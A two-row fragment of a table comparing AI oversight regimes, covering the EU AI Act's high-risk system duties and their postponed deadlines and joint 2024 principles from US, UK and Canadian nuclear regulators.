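| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | No | Risk management, documentation, human oversight, assessment before sale | Checking continued compliance | Duties postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 |
| US, UK and Canadian nuclear regulators | No | Existing nuclear requirements, with evidence in proportion to the possible harm | Detecting loss of performance | Joint principles, 2024 |
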